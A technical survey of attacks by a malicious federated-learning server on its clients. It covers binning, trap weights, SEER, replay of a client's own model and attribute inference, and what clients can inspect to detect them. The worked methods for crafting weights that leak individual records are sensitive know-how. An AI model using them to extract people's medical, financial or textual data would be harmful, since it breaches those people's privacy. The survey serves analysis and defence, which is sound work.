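# Attacks by a malicious server on federated learning clients, and how clients can detect them

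## What a client sends, receives and can check

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party (a "client", which may be a phone or a whole hospital) downloads the current model from a central server, trains it on its own records and returns the result. The server merges the results into a new model, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data but much of it is too private to log in a data centre. Google later used the method to train next-word prediction for its Android keyboard, and Apple used it to train speech recognition for Siri. Hospitals and banks have built their own systems for medical records and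 fraud detection.

A client's records stay with the client, but the server still receives some information about them, because training on the records changes the model and the server sees the change. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that federated learning still requires "some trust of the server".

### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. The server selects some clients; a phone might be available only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then broadcasts the current weights, the numbers that make up the model, along with a training program. Each selected client runs the program on its own data. The server aggregates the results, then updates the shared model. The client therefore receives both code and weights from a server it may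 have reason to distrust.

Two algorithms account for most of the literature. Write $\theta^t$ for the model that the server broadcasts in round $t$, $n_c$ for the number of records at client $c$, $n$ for the total over the participating clients, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client computes $g_c$, the average gradient of the loss over its records. The loss measures the model's error, and the gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise that error fastest. The server steps the other way:

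$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\, g_c$$

The result is the same if each client takes the step itself, computing $\theta_c^t = \theta^t - \eta g_c$, and the server averages the models that come back. McMahan and colleagues built FedAvg (federated averaging) on this equivalence, for once the client returns a model there is no reason to stop at one step. The client splits its records into minibatches of size $B$, makes $E$ passes over them, and for every minibatch $b$ applies

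$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta; b)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. It uploads the final $\theta_c^t$, and the server computes

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\, \theta_c^t$$

A client that makes 20 passes over 600 records in minibatches of 50 takes 240 steps before it uploads anything. Some versions weight all clients equally instead of by number of records.

Most attacks start by computing the pseudo-gradient of client $c$, which is the model it received minus the model it returned, $\Delta_c^t = \theta^t - \theta_c^t$. After a single step on the full dataset this equals $\eta g_c$, so the server can recover the gradient exactly. After many steps it is $\eta$ times the sum of the gradients at each step, which is no longer the gradient of the loss at any one model. This is why it is called a pseudo-gradient, although *FDA-Opt* (2025) points out that an optimiser can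 treat it like a true gradient.

*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) showed that FedAvg amounts to plain gradient descent on the averaged pseudo-gradient with a server learning rate of 1. (The paper writes the difference with the opposite sign.) The server can also use other learning rates or update rules. The paper proposed running adaptive optimisers on the server, including Adam, which scales the step for each weight by the history of its gradients. Such optimisers are better run on the server because a single client usually has too little data for reliable statistics and often keeps nothing between rounds. An honest server may therefore send a model that is not the average of the uploads, which makes it harder for a client to tell whether the server is malicious.

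### Passive and active servers

A server that receives individual uploads has both what it sent, $\theta^t$, and what the client returned, $\theta_c^t$, for every round in which the client takes part. A passive server (often called "honest-but-curious") follows the protocol and studies these pairs. A client cannot detect this by inspecting models, because the server sends exactly what an honest server would send. An active server changes what it sends to learn more, and a client could in principle detect those changes.

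Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, made an early measurement of how much an attacker gains by turning active. Their attacker tried to tell whether a given image was in the training data of a network for CIFAR100, a standard collection of small pictures. Guessing would be right half the time. A passive server was right 79.2% of the time, an active one 82.1%, and an active one that also isolated one participant during the updates 87.3%.

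For recovering whole images, a server that tampers seems to have a larger advantage over one that only observes, mainly because the passive attack has worked poorly under realistic conditions. In the passive attack, the server usually starts from random noise, computes the update that this fake image would have caused, and adjusts the image until its update matches the real one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran such attacks against modern image classifiers and three object detectors. They judged reconstruction "improbable" in configurations tuned for performance, even when the client trains on one image at a time. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that the several local steps of ordinary FedAvg already make these attacks harder. Both results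 cover images, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether theirs carries over to text or tables. They also set aside attackers who have a generative model of the client's kind of data. Within those limits, an operator who wants a client's images has a reason to tamper, because observing alone may not recover them.

### What the attacker is after

The attacks differ in how much the attacker knows beforehand. In attribute inference he already has most of a record and wants one hidden field. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, used among others a set of 1,339 medical insurance records with age, gender, body mass index, number of children, region, smoking status and the amount billed. The clients train a model to predict the bill. The attacker knows the bill and every other field except whether the person smokes, and tries both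 answers:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s}\ \ell\big(\theta, (x^{p}, s, y)\big)$$

Here $x^p$ stands for the known fields, $y$ for the bill and $s$ for the candidate answer. The attacker keeps the candidate that gives the smaller loss. The attack works better the more closely the model $\theta$ fits this client's own records, so the attacker would most like to have the optimal local model, which minimises the loss on that client's data alone. FedAvg is not designed to produce that model. The attacker also needs to know a great deal in advance, but an insurer that paid the bills might know nearly all of it.

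Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a client trained on a particular complete record. An active server can do this more accurately by slightly changing the weights to increase the loss on that record, sending them to the client, and observing the effect of the client's training. If the client has the record, training abruptly reduces the gradient on it; otherwise, the gradient changes gradually.

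Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, doubts that membership inference matters much in practice. If Alice finds that a record matching what she knows of her neighbour Neil was in the training data, the record may still belong to somebody else with the same age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data cover the whole population, Alice already knew that Neil was in them, and she learns something new about him only if all the matching records agree on it. This objection is fair when the attacker has a finished model and partial knowledge of the record, but it is weaker when the attacker has the exact record, such as a particular scan, because a coincidental match is then unlikely. Domingo-Ferrer also grants that membership can itself be the secret. For example, if a hospital department joins a federation with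 data from its heart-failure patients, anyone who learns that a person is in that training set also learns that the person has heart failure.

He is also unworried by property inference, which aims to learn general facts about a dataset, such as whether it contains noisy images. But he makes an exception when a federated learning client is a phone holding its owner's health measurements, because a property of that dataset is an attribute of a person.

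Reconstruction asks for the most and can start from the least: the attacker wants the training examples themselves. In simple models they sometimes lie in plain view. McMahan and colleagues noted in 2016 that if a model takes as input a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient are exactly the words the user typed. Deeper networks blend the contributions of many examples, and an active server tries to undo the blending. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, do so for tables of numbers, choosing the weights so that single records separate out, with an algebraic test by which the attacker can confirm that a recovered record is genuine. That matters because a wrongly reconstructed face looks wrong, whereas a wrongly reconstructed row of figures looks like any other row. (Some papers count attribute inference as a kind of reconstruction.)

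Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that, under the project's conditions, local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose. It based this conclusion on what such attacks could do, and nobody had caught a server carrying one out. Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended.

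### What the client can inspect

Papers on attacks tend to assume that a client applies whatever model arrives and sends back the result. Guo and colleagues recommend that clients validate the model first. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) lists what a defending client has for this check: its private data, the agreed architecture (the arrangement of layers, not their weights), the model just received, the update computed from it, and the model the client trained in the last round it joined. Keeping that last model requires storing one extra copy. A client with more disk space could keep every model it has received and returned.

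A client can compare the model's architecture with the one it agreed to, look for odd patterns in the weights, and compare the new model with earlier ones. It can also measure the incoming model's loss on its own records before training, then watch how the loss and gradients behave during training. The client also needs to check the training program, because running unexamined code leaves it open to attack even if it has examined the weights.

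A client does not see the other clients' uploads, the models the server sent them, or how the server calculated the next model from the uploads. Suppose, for example, that a model trained with FedAvg has a single weight, with value 1.0. Hospital A has 100 records and returns 0.6, and hospital B has 300 and returns 0.8, so the honest average is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.75. If the server sends A the value 0.5 instead, A can deduce only that B must have returned about 0.47, even if A knows both record counts and trusts the formula. Some upload from B would explain any value A receives, so A cannot prove by arithmetic alone that the server cheated. A has to judge whether the upload it would need to assume is plausible. With more clients, or an undisclosed rule on the server, there are more possible explanations.

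Secure aggregation protocols use cryptography to let the server learn only the total of the clients' uploads, which protects against a server that reads them individually. They do not by themselves show the client the true average.

On a phone, it is also unclear who "the client" is. In principle, someone with full control of the device can inspect every message from the server. In practice, Google supplies both the keyboard app and the server, and a detector written and installed by the server's operator gives users little assurance against that operator. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that, in Google's earlier system, device owners could inspect the software on their devices with substantial effort but could not verify what ran on the server.

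### Institutions that stay and phones that come and go

A client has old models worth comparing only if it takes part often enough. Federated learning is called cross-silo when the clients are organisations, and cross-device when they are phones or other devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures.

| | Institutions (cross-silo) | Phones (cross-device) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
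| Participation | may join every round | likely once per training task |
| Memory between rounds | yes | assumed none |
| Can the server address one client by name? | yes | no |

Institutional clients usually run in data centres, as *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) observes, and most of them can join every round. Such a client can compare what it uploaded last round with the model it receives this round. Regular participation also helps an attacker who needs several consecutive exchanges with one target. In Diana and colleagues' experiments on insurance and census records, every client took part in every round.

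Phones, by contrast, contribute to few rounds. In one run of Google's earlier system, for a Japanese keyboard model, 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed over 3,000 rounds. With 6,500 devices per round, each participating device contributed a little over twice on average. For an English model, the system let a device contribute at most once every 144 hours. After 5,000 rounds, no device could have contributed more than eight times, and at least 561 rounds passed between a device's contributions. A phone that kept its last upload would be comparing it with a model changed by hundreds of rounds of honest training, so its owner could learn very little from a large difference. That leaves only the checks a phone can make using the current model and its own data.

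Google's newer system for the same keyboard, which Daly and colleagues describe, doesn't train on the phone. The phone uploads encrypted training data, and secure hardware on the server side trains the model, so the phone has no incoming model to examine. The system's safeguard is a public log of the programs allowed to process the data.

A careful client that trains locally has only the model it receives, its own records and perhaps saved copies of earlier models. It cannot check the model against a known correct value, because honest servers differ in how they weight clients, which optimiser they run and how much noise they add for privacy. It can only judge whether an honest server would have sent the model.

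## Manipulations that plant a data leak in the model

An active server can choose weights that make a client's update easy to decode. The client trains as usual, but its update contains individual records almost intact, whereas weights from an honest server would have blended them. The signs a client could find by inspecting the model depend on what the server had to change.

### Why a linear layer leaks

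Most of these attacks exploit a property of linear layers (also called fully connected layers), in which every neuron receives every input. A neuron multiplies the inputs $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a bias $b$, giving $z = w \cdot x + b$. The result usually passes through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Write $\delta$ for the derivative of the loss $\ell$ with respect to $z$. When $z$ is positive, the chain rule gives

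$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \delta$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. When $z$ is negative, the ReLU's derivative is zero, so both gradients are zero.

Suppose a client trains on one insurance record, a 40-year-old smoker with a body mass index of 27, coded as (40, 27, 1), and $\delta$ is 0.02. The weight gradient is (0.8, 0.54, 0.02) and the bias gradient is 0.02, so dividing the first by the second gives exactly (40, 27, 1). If the client instead uploads its model after one training step, the server can do the same division with the pseudo-gradient, because the learning rate cancels.

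When two records activate the neuron, their gradients add up. A 60-year-old non-smoker with a body mass index of 31 and a $\delta$ of 0.06 contributes (3.6, 1.86, 0) and 0.06. The server now divides (4.4, 2.4, 0.02) by 0.08 and gets (55, 30, 0.25), which is an age of 55, a body mass index of 30 and a smoking value of 0.25. This is a weighted mean of the two records, and the server does not know the weights. Diana and colleagues derive the general case, in which the division returns a mixture of all the records that activate the neuron. To recover a real record, the attacker needs a neuron that only one record activates, or two neurons whose sets of active records differ by one record, which a passive server sometimes gets by chance.

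### Crafted weights

Fowl and colleagues showed in 2022 how to arrange this on purpose, with a method now called binning, which Carletti and colleagues explain step by step. The server gives every neuron in a linear layer the same weights, so they all measure the same quantity, such as the brightness of an image. It gives each neuron a different bias, so each becomes active at a different threshold. The server picks the thresholds using its own data, which resemble the client's, so that the client's records should spread evenly over the bins between thresholds.

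In the insurance example, the layer could measure age, with thresholds at 30 and 50. Both people activate the neuron with the lower threshold, but only the 60-year-old activates the one with the higher threshold. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (0.8, 0.54, 0.02) and 0.02, which is again the 40-year-old's contribution. The subtraction works only if each record has the same $\delta$ at both neurons, so the server also makes the weights of the next layer uniform.

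Binning fails for records that share a bin. If $N$ records fall independently into $k$ equally likely bins, a given record is alone in its bin with probability $(1 - 1/k)^{N-1}$. By this formula, the server recovers about 37% of a large batch when there are as many bins as records, and 78% when there are four times as many bins as records. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best ratio in practice at about four neurons per record.

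The layer must also receive the raw records, but image classifiers usually have their linear layers last, after convolutional layers that pick out local patterns. Fowl and colleagues therefore inserted a new linear layer at the front. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil* that this can fail even if the client checks nothing, because the standard loading functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow either raise an error or ignore weights for layers that the client's model lacks. This protects only clients that build the model from their own code, since a program supplied by the server can build the extra layer itself.

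Later attacks kept the agreed architecture. Boenisch and colleagues set "trap weights" in an existing linear layer, chosen so that few records activate any one neuron. In an image classifier, they also had to make the convolutional layers copy their input so that the image reached the linear layer unaltered. Gong and colleagues note that this copying loses part of the image, because pixels are normally rescaled to centre on zero and the ReLUs before the linear layer erase the negative values.

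LOKI (Zhao et al., 2024) targets secure aggregation. The server sends each client different convolutional filters, so that the clients' contributions end up in different parts of the total and the server can separate them. Like the attack by Fowl and colleagues, LOKI depends on an inserted layer.

Wen and colleagues (2022) instead altered the final classification layer, setting most of its weights to zero. This magnifies one example's gradient until it dominates the batch. The server then runs an ordinary passive reconstruction on what is nearly a single image's gradient. The method works on large batches, which defeat passive attacks, but it recovers only one image per batch.

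Scale-MIA, which Shi and co-workers published in 2025, applies binning to a classifier's existing linear layers. The server recovers the network's internal representation of each image, then uses a pretrained decoder to reconstruct the image. Gong and colleagues object that the decoder needs training data similar to the client's, so the attack may not work on unfamiliar kinds of images.

### Neurons trained to respond to one record

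In membership inference, the server already has a record and tries to learn whether the client's data includes it. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) does this with one neuron. The server uses its own data to train the neuron to be active for the target record and inactive for everything else. If the client's update has a non-zero gradient at that neuron, the server concludes that the client has the record.

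The neuron is in the second linear layer. A first-layer neuron can only divide records by a flat boundary, which Nguyen and colleagues show cannot in general separate one record from all the others. A second-layer neuron can form a boundary that bends around the target. The server changes only the weights of this neuron and of the first-layer neurons that feed it.

Across 10,000 trials on each of three image collections, the attack was right nearly every time after a single round. The active attack of Nasr and colleagues needed repeated rounds and was right less often. However, the clients in the newer test computed one gradient on a batch of only 20 to 100 images. A client with many thousands of records is more likely to hold another record that activates the neuron, which the server would mistake for the target.

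Adding noise to the data gives the client limited protection. Under local differential privacy, a client randomises each record before training, and a smaller value of the parameter $\varepsilon$ means more noise and stronger protection. Nguyen and colleagues counter this by training the neuron on many noisy copies of the target. Their attack was still right at least 77% of the time at $\varepsilon = 5$ and about 99% at $\varepsilon = 9$. At $\varepsilon = 3$ or $4$, its success rate fell as low as 58% on one dataset, where guessing gives 50%. At $\varepsilon = 1$ or $2$, the noise severely damaged the model's accuracy on its intended task.

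*Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning* (Gomes, Mendes and Vilela) adapts the idea to infer a hidden field in a record. A straightforward version plants one neuron for each possible value, such as one for the record with "smoker" filled in and one for the same record with "non-smoker", and checks which of them the client's data activate. This did little better than guessing on a dataset of celebrity portraits with labelled features, because other people's records activated the neurons about 10% of the time.

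Their better attack uses one neuron and reads the answer from the sign of its gradient. It replaces the ReLU with an activation function called ELU, whose derivative is

$$f'(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & z > 0 \\ a e^{z} & z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

and gives $a$ a negative value. Take $a = -1$. The server trains the neuron so that the target record produces, for example, $z = 3$ if the person smokes and $z = -0.1$ if not, while everyone else's record produces about $-10$. The derivatives are then 1, about $-0.9$ and about $-0.00005$. A positive gradient means a smoker, a negative one a non-smoker, and a value near zero means that the client does not have the record. With a positive $a$ the derivative could never be negative, so a client that insists on a ReLU or an ordinary ELU rules out this version of the attack.

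Gomes and colleagues scored the attack by how reliably it ranks people who have an attribute above people who lack it, counting only thresholds with at most 25% false positives. Guessing scores 50%. On the portraits, the attack scored around 80% or more for every attribute it targeted, and above 90% for the best, when the target was in the training data. It did no better than guessing for people outside the training data, so the information came from the clients' records. The second dataset held about 65,000 decisions by 93 phone users on whether to grant an app a permission. The score on this dataset passed 70% for only a few attributes, and for all but one of them the attack did about as well on records that no client had trained on. In those cases the server could have inferred most of what it learned without the clients' data.

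The server in this attack sends every client the same model and needs only the sum of the uploads, so secure aggregation does not stop it. The portrait model regained its full accuracy after a few more rounds of training, so a client that watches accuracy would have only a short time to notice the attack.

### SEER and Geminio

SEER, by Garov and colleagues (2024), extends the training to the whole shared model. Before sending the model out, the server trains it together with a secret decoder that it keeps. The decoder has two parts: a "disaggregator" $d$, which filters one image's contribution out of the batch gradient, and a "reconstructor" $r$, which turns the result into a picture. Wang and Li give the objective as

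$$\| r(d(g_{\text{rec}})) - x_{\text{rec}} \|^2 + \alpha \sum_i \| d(g_i) \|^2$$

where $x_{\text{rec}}$ is the image to steal, $g_{\text{rec}}$ its gradient and $g_i$ the gradients of the other images. Minimising the left-hand term makes the reconstruction accurate. The sum on the right pushes the other images' contributions towards zero once they pass through the filter, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Without the filter no image stands out, so a client that compares the size of its images' gradients sees nothing odd. SEER can steal an image from a batch of 512.

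The server picks the victim by a property, such as being the darkest image in the batch. Wang and Li argue that this works only because of batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales each activation by the mean and variance over the batch. Such a layer makes each image's gradient depend on the other images, so the server can select an image by how it compares with the rest of its batch, and exactly one image is the darkest. Without the layer, the server has to set a fixed threshold in advance, such as a brightness level the image must fall below. Even with the best threshold, the chance that exactly one image in a large batch meets it is about $1/e$, or 37%, whereas SEER's measured rate is above 90%.

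Many newer networks use layer or group normalisation, which normalises each image separately. Batch normalisation also tends to work badly in federated learning, because clients with different data compute different statistics. Wang and Li conclude that SEER would fail on most current models. That conclusion seems too strong for a client that takes part often, because if the rest of the attack still succeeded on 37% of batches, ten independent attempts would isolate at least one image with 99% probability.

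Wang and Li also argue that local training weakens SEER. The client trains the model for classification, so every local step moves the weights away from the values SEER's decoder needs. The original SEER paper reported that the attack weakened markedly after five rounds of FedSGD, and a FedAvg client may take hundreds of steps before it uploads its update. The argument is plausible, but they base it on equations, and the attacks they run in the body of the paper are gradient magnification and Fowl and colleagues' inserted layer, not SEER. A client that trains for many steps on a model without batch normalisation has good reason to worry less about SEER, but it has no direct measurement to rely on.

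Geminio (Shan et al., 2025) lets the attacker describe the images it wants in ordinary language. A model that relates pictures to text then guides the training of the malicious weights, so that the server reconstructs the images that match the description.

### What the attacks of 2026 require

The newest attacks differ most in how much of the client's training the server must control. The attacks by Diana and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues alter only weights and biases. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also replaces an activation function. *FedCVESA* (Li, Zhang and Luo, 2026) assumes that the server can rewrite the loss that targeted clients minimise.

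| Attack | What the server changes | What it knows beforehand | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana and colleagues | weights and biases | the range of each input | three-layer linear networks |
| Gong and colleagues | weights and biases | that inputs are normalised and compress well | four-layer networks |
| Shi and colleagues | weights and activation function of one added module | similar text | language models, mostly up to 3 billion weights |
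| Li and colleagues | the targets' training loss and the averaging rule | the training set-up | image classifiers up to ResNet18 |

Diana and colleagues repeat the binning over several rounds. With 1,000 neurons, the first round divides the range of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs into 999 slices. The server drops the empty slices and divides the others more finely in the next round. To check whether a slice holds a single record, the server repeats the slicing with different weights in the last layer, which changes how strongly each record contributes. The result for a single record points in the same direction both times, but the direction shifts if the slice holds two records, because they mix in new proportions.

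On 2,048 census income records, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, with no false ones. An earlier attack by the same group needed 20 rounds, even with an ideal setting that no real attacker would know. After four rounds, about 430 of the earlier attack's roughly 1,430 reconstructions were mixtures of several people, and the attacker could not tell which.

In this experiment the client took one step per round on its full dataset, so it computed every update from the same records. That could describe a hospital that joins every round, but not a phone that takes part only twice during training. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) also assumes that the client returns a single gradient, and proposes altering either weights or biases to separate the records within one round.

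Gong and colleagues address the loss of information before the linear layer, which stopped trap weights. They use binning to recover the activations that enter the layer, then work back to the image. There are usually more unknown pixels than known activations, so many images could produce the same activations. But natural images compress well, because most of their coefficients are close to zero when the images are written in a suitable form. The server therefore searches the images that would produce those activations for the one with the fewest large coefficients.

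In the four-layer convolutional network, this attack recovered about seven times as many images from batches of 256 as trap weights did. The reconstructions were also much sharper than those from Fowl and colleagues' method adapted to the same network. The theory predicts that the error stays bounded in deeper networks, provided all convolutional layers after the first copy their input. Trap weights also require these copying layers, which are visibly unusual.

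Shi and colleagues attack the fine-tuning of language models, where a client typically freezes the main model and trains small added modules called adapters. Clients usually train these with the optimizers Adam or AdamW, which carry information from each step into the next and so mix the gradients of different records. The attack avoids this by giving each record its own neuron. The server replaces the ReLU with a function that is active only within a narrow range of inputs, so that ideally only one record activates each neuron, and only once during local training.

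AdamW still hides part of the gradient. For a neuron that is updated once, the update reveals roughly the sign of each gradient entry but not its size. The server can identify many words, or similar ones, from this. In one example, "parted ways as business partners" was recovered as "parted routes since business partners". With plain gradient descent, the recovered text was nearly perfect.

The target client had 800 texts and the server used 2,000 neurons. The server recovered between 53% and 80% of the texts, depending on the model, the optimiser and the texts used. The binning formula above predicts 67%. When the server prepared the attack with a different kind of text, recovery fell to as little as 25%. The adapter adds the same number to every entry of a text's representation, and the normalisation layer after it subtracts that number, so the model's accuracy hardly changes.

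The target took 16 local steps, so this is a counterexample to any general claim that several local steps protect a client. But those steps, with batches of 50, made only one pass over the 800 texts. The attack relies on each text activating its neuron only once, and a second pass would activate it again. The server also needs the client to run an activation function that ordinary adapters do not have, so a client that builds the adapter from its own code would block the attack as described.

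Li and colleagues ask for the most control. Their server adds a term to the loss on the target clients, which then minimise

$$\ell_{\text{task}} - \gamma\, \text{corr}(\theta_{\text{carrier}}, d)$$

Here $d$ is a list of pixel values from the client's own images, $\theta_{\text{carrier}}$ is an equally long list of weights from across the model, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the attack. Training makes the two lists increasingly correlated, until the server can read the weights in order, rescale them and see the image. A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset takes up 3,072 of the 11 million weights in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. With five targets and one image each, the average error was about 5% per pixel at the best setting, and the model's accuracy stayed near 81%.

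A client that writes its own training loop is safe from this attack, because the server cannot add the term. A client that runs the server's program could inspect the first model it receives and find nothing wrong, since the images enter the weights only later. Averaging with other clients' uploads would erase the images, so the server leaves the few thousand carrier weights out of the average and sends back the values that the target last uploaded, as replay does with the entire model.

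## Replay: returning a client's own model

In the simplest active attack, the server sends a client back the model it uploaded in the last round instead of the average. The server doesn't need to craft any weights. The client trains the model further on the same records and uploads the result, which the server sends back again. The other clients can still receive the ordinary shared model.

In an honest round, averaging moves each client's model towards weights that suit the other clients' data. In a replay attack, the server returns the client's own model, so the other clients' data has no such effect. If the client uses plain gradient descent, which carries nothing over between rounds, it takes the same steps it would take training alone. Its model therefore moves towards its optimal local model, $\theta_c^*$.

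In the earlier one-weight example, hospital A received 1.0 and returned 0.6, and the honest average was 0.75. Suppose 0.5 is the best weight for A's own records and each round of training closes 80% of the gap to it. An honest server sends 0.75, and A returns 0.55. A server that replays sends back A's 0.6, and A returns 0.52. If the server keeps replaying, A returns 0.504 and then about 0.501.

To replay a client's model, the server has to read that client's individual upload, so secure aggregation prevents replay when it works as intended. The client can't detect replay by checking for unusual weights, because it produced the weights itself, but a client that kept its last upload could spot the exact match.

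### How fast the client approaches its optimal local model

For least squares regression, the rate has an exact formula. Let $X$ be the table of the client's inputs, with one row per record, and $y$ the list of targets. The client minimises the mean squared error $\frac{1}{n_c}\|X\theta - y\|^2$. The matrix $C = \frac{2}{n_c}X^\top X$ is the curvature of this loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. The gradient at $\theta$ is $C(\theta - \theta_c^*)$, so one step on the full dataset multiplies the remaining error $\theta - \theta_c^*$ by $I - \eta C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

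Diana and colleagues, in their paper on attribute inference, work out the result of $K$ such steps in one round. Applying their formula again in every replayed round gives the following derivation, which is not a measurement. If the client starts from $\theta_0$, then after $r$ rounds its model $\theta_r$ satisfies

$$\theta_r - \theta_c^* = (I - \eta C)^{Kr}\,(\theta_0 - \theta_c^*)$$

Along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $h$, the curvature is $h$ and each round multiplies the distance by $(1 - \eta h)^K$. The distance soon vanishes if $h$ is large, but the client's model hardly moves if $h$ is close to zero, because the factor is then close to one.

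Low curvature means that changing the weights in that direction barely changes the predictions on this client's records. A rarely filled-in field produces low curvature. Suppose a model has two inputs whose columns in $X$ are orthogonal. The first has a mean square of 1, so its curvature is 2. The second is a yes/no field that is true for one record in a hundred, so its curvature is 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10 steps per round, one round leaves 11% of the distance in the first weight and 98% in the second. After ten rounds, the first weight is correct to nine decimal places if it started at a distance of 1. The second still has 82% of its distance left and needs about 230 rounds in total to come within 1%.

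This barely shows in the training loss. A distance $a$ in a direction of curvature $h$ adds $ha^2/2$ to the mean squared error, so if the second weight also started at a distance of 1, its remaining distance after ten rounds adds less than 0.007. An attacker who stops when the loss levels off may still have the wrong weight for the field he wants.

A higher learning rate helps only up to a point, because steps that are too large overshoot in the steepest direction. The analysis by Diana and colleagues assumes that $\eta$ is at most $1/h_{\max}$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. At that limit, reducing the error in every direction to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value takes roughly

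$$r \approx \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{h_{\max}}{h_{\min}}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds, with $h_{\min}$ the smallest curvature. In the example, this still comes to 46 rounds for an error of 1%.

Minibatches add random error to each step, because the gradient on a few records differs from the gradient on all of them. With a constant learning rate, the client's model eventually fluctuates around $\theta_c^*$ without settling on it. Neural networks have no comparable formula and may have many minima. In their experiments, Diana and colleagues find a network's "optimal" local model by running Adam on the client's data for very many iterations.

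### What the servers in earlier attacks send

Replay grew out of attacks that isolate a participant, and the early papers are vague about the model that an isolated participant receives. Nasr and colleagues describe a server that withholds the aggregate and the other participants' updates from its target, but they give no formula for what it sends instead. They probably mean replay, because averaging over a single participant returns that participant's own model. They wanted to improve membership inference, and reasoned that a model never mixed with others stores more information about its own training set. Isolation alone raised the attack's accuracy on one image classifier from 79.2% to 84.3%. In a stronger version, the server also alters the weights to increase the loss on the records it is testing, so the target no longer receives its own upload unchanged.

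Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, used isolation to reconstruct images. Their server trains a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The server sends the target an "isolated version of the shared model", as if the target were the only client of a separate server. This model shares its weights with the attacker's discriminator. The server adds the target's update to it, trains it further on generated images and other real images, and sends it out again. The target gets back its own upload plus some training by the attacker, so this is not pure replay. The shared model's accuracy fell slightly during the attack.

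In *A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, Lyu and Chen (2021) applied isolation to attribute inference. Their active server isolates the target and creates "a local view of the model for it". They take this description from Nasr and colleagues and again give no formula. They contrast this with the ordinary case, where the downloaded model combines all the participants' updates. With two co-authors, Lyu and Chen extended the work in *Practical Attribute Reconstruction Attack Against Federated Learning* (2022), where they also used the recovered attributes to infer the same attribute for people in no client's training data.

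Diana and colleagues state the rule explicitly. They say that in both of these papers the active server sends the target its own model $\theta_c^{t-1}$ in each attacked round, which leads the client to compute its optimal local model. They propose imitating Adam as a refinement, partly because the client would then not receive exactly the model it had sent.

### Two ways to infer a hidden field

Isolation only changes which models the attacker sees. He can match gradients or compare losses to infer facts from those models, such as whether a person smokes.

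Gradient matching is the method in both papers on attribute reconstruction. The attacker knows every field of the client's records except the hidden one. He fills in a guess for each record, computes the gradient that the completed records would produce, and compares it with the pseudo-gradient he observed. Write $\mathcal{L}_c(\theta; s)$ for the client's average loss when the hidden fields take the values $s = (s_1, \dots, s_{n_c})$. The attacker solves

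$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s}\ \sum_{t} \cos\!\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}_c(\theta^t; s),\ \Delta_c^t\big)$$

where the sum runs over the rounds he uses and $\cos(u,v) = u\cdot v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. Because it ignores length, the learning rate drops out. Lyu and Chen also argue that ordinary distance is a poor guide when vectors have very many entries, though it worked better than cosine similarity on small sets of DNA sequences.

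With a yes/no field and 1,000 records, there are $2^{1000}$ combinations of guesses, too many to try. The attacker instead gives each record a probability for each value and adjusts all the probabilities by gradient ascent, using the Gumbel-softmax to make the choice among categories differentiable.

The method weakens as the dataset grows, because the attacker must infer the missing field of every record from one gradient. Suppose the model is linear and two people have the same known fields but different bills, and exactly one of them smokes. If the attacker reverses the guess about which one smokes, the gradient changes only in the entry for smoking, by $2/n_c$ times the difference between the bills. Among 10,000 records, that change is easy to miss. In Lyu and Chen's tests on shopping records, accuracy for one field fell from 100% with 50 records to 83% with 1,000.

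The other method is the loss comparison introduced earlier, in which the attacker tries each value for one person and keeps the one with the smaller loss. It treats people separately, so he needs to know only that person's other fields and target value, such as the bill. Gradient matching can work without the target value. Lyu and Chen used it to recover unknown labels perfectly on two datasets with two classes each.

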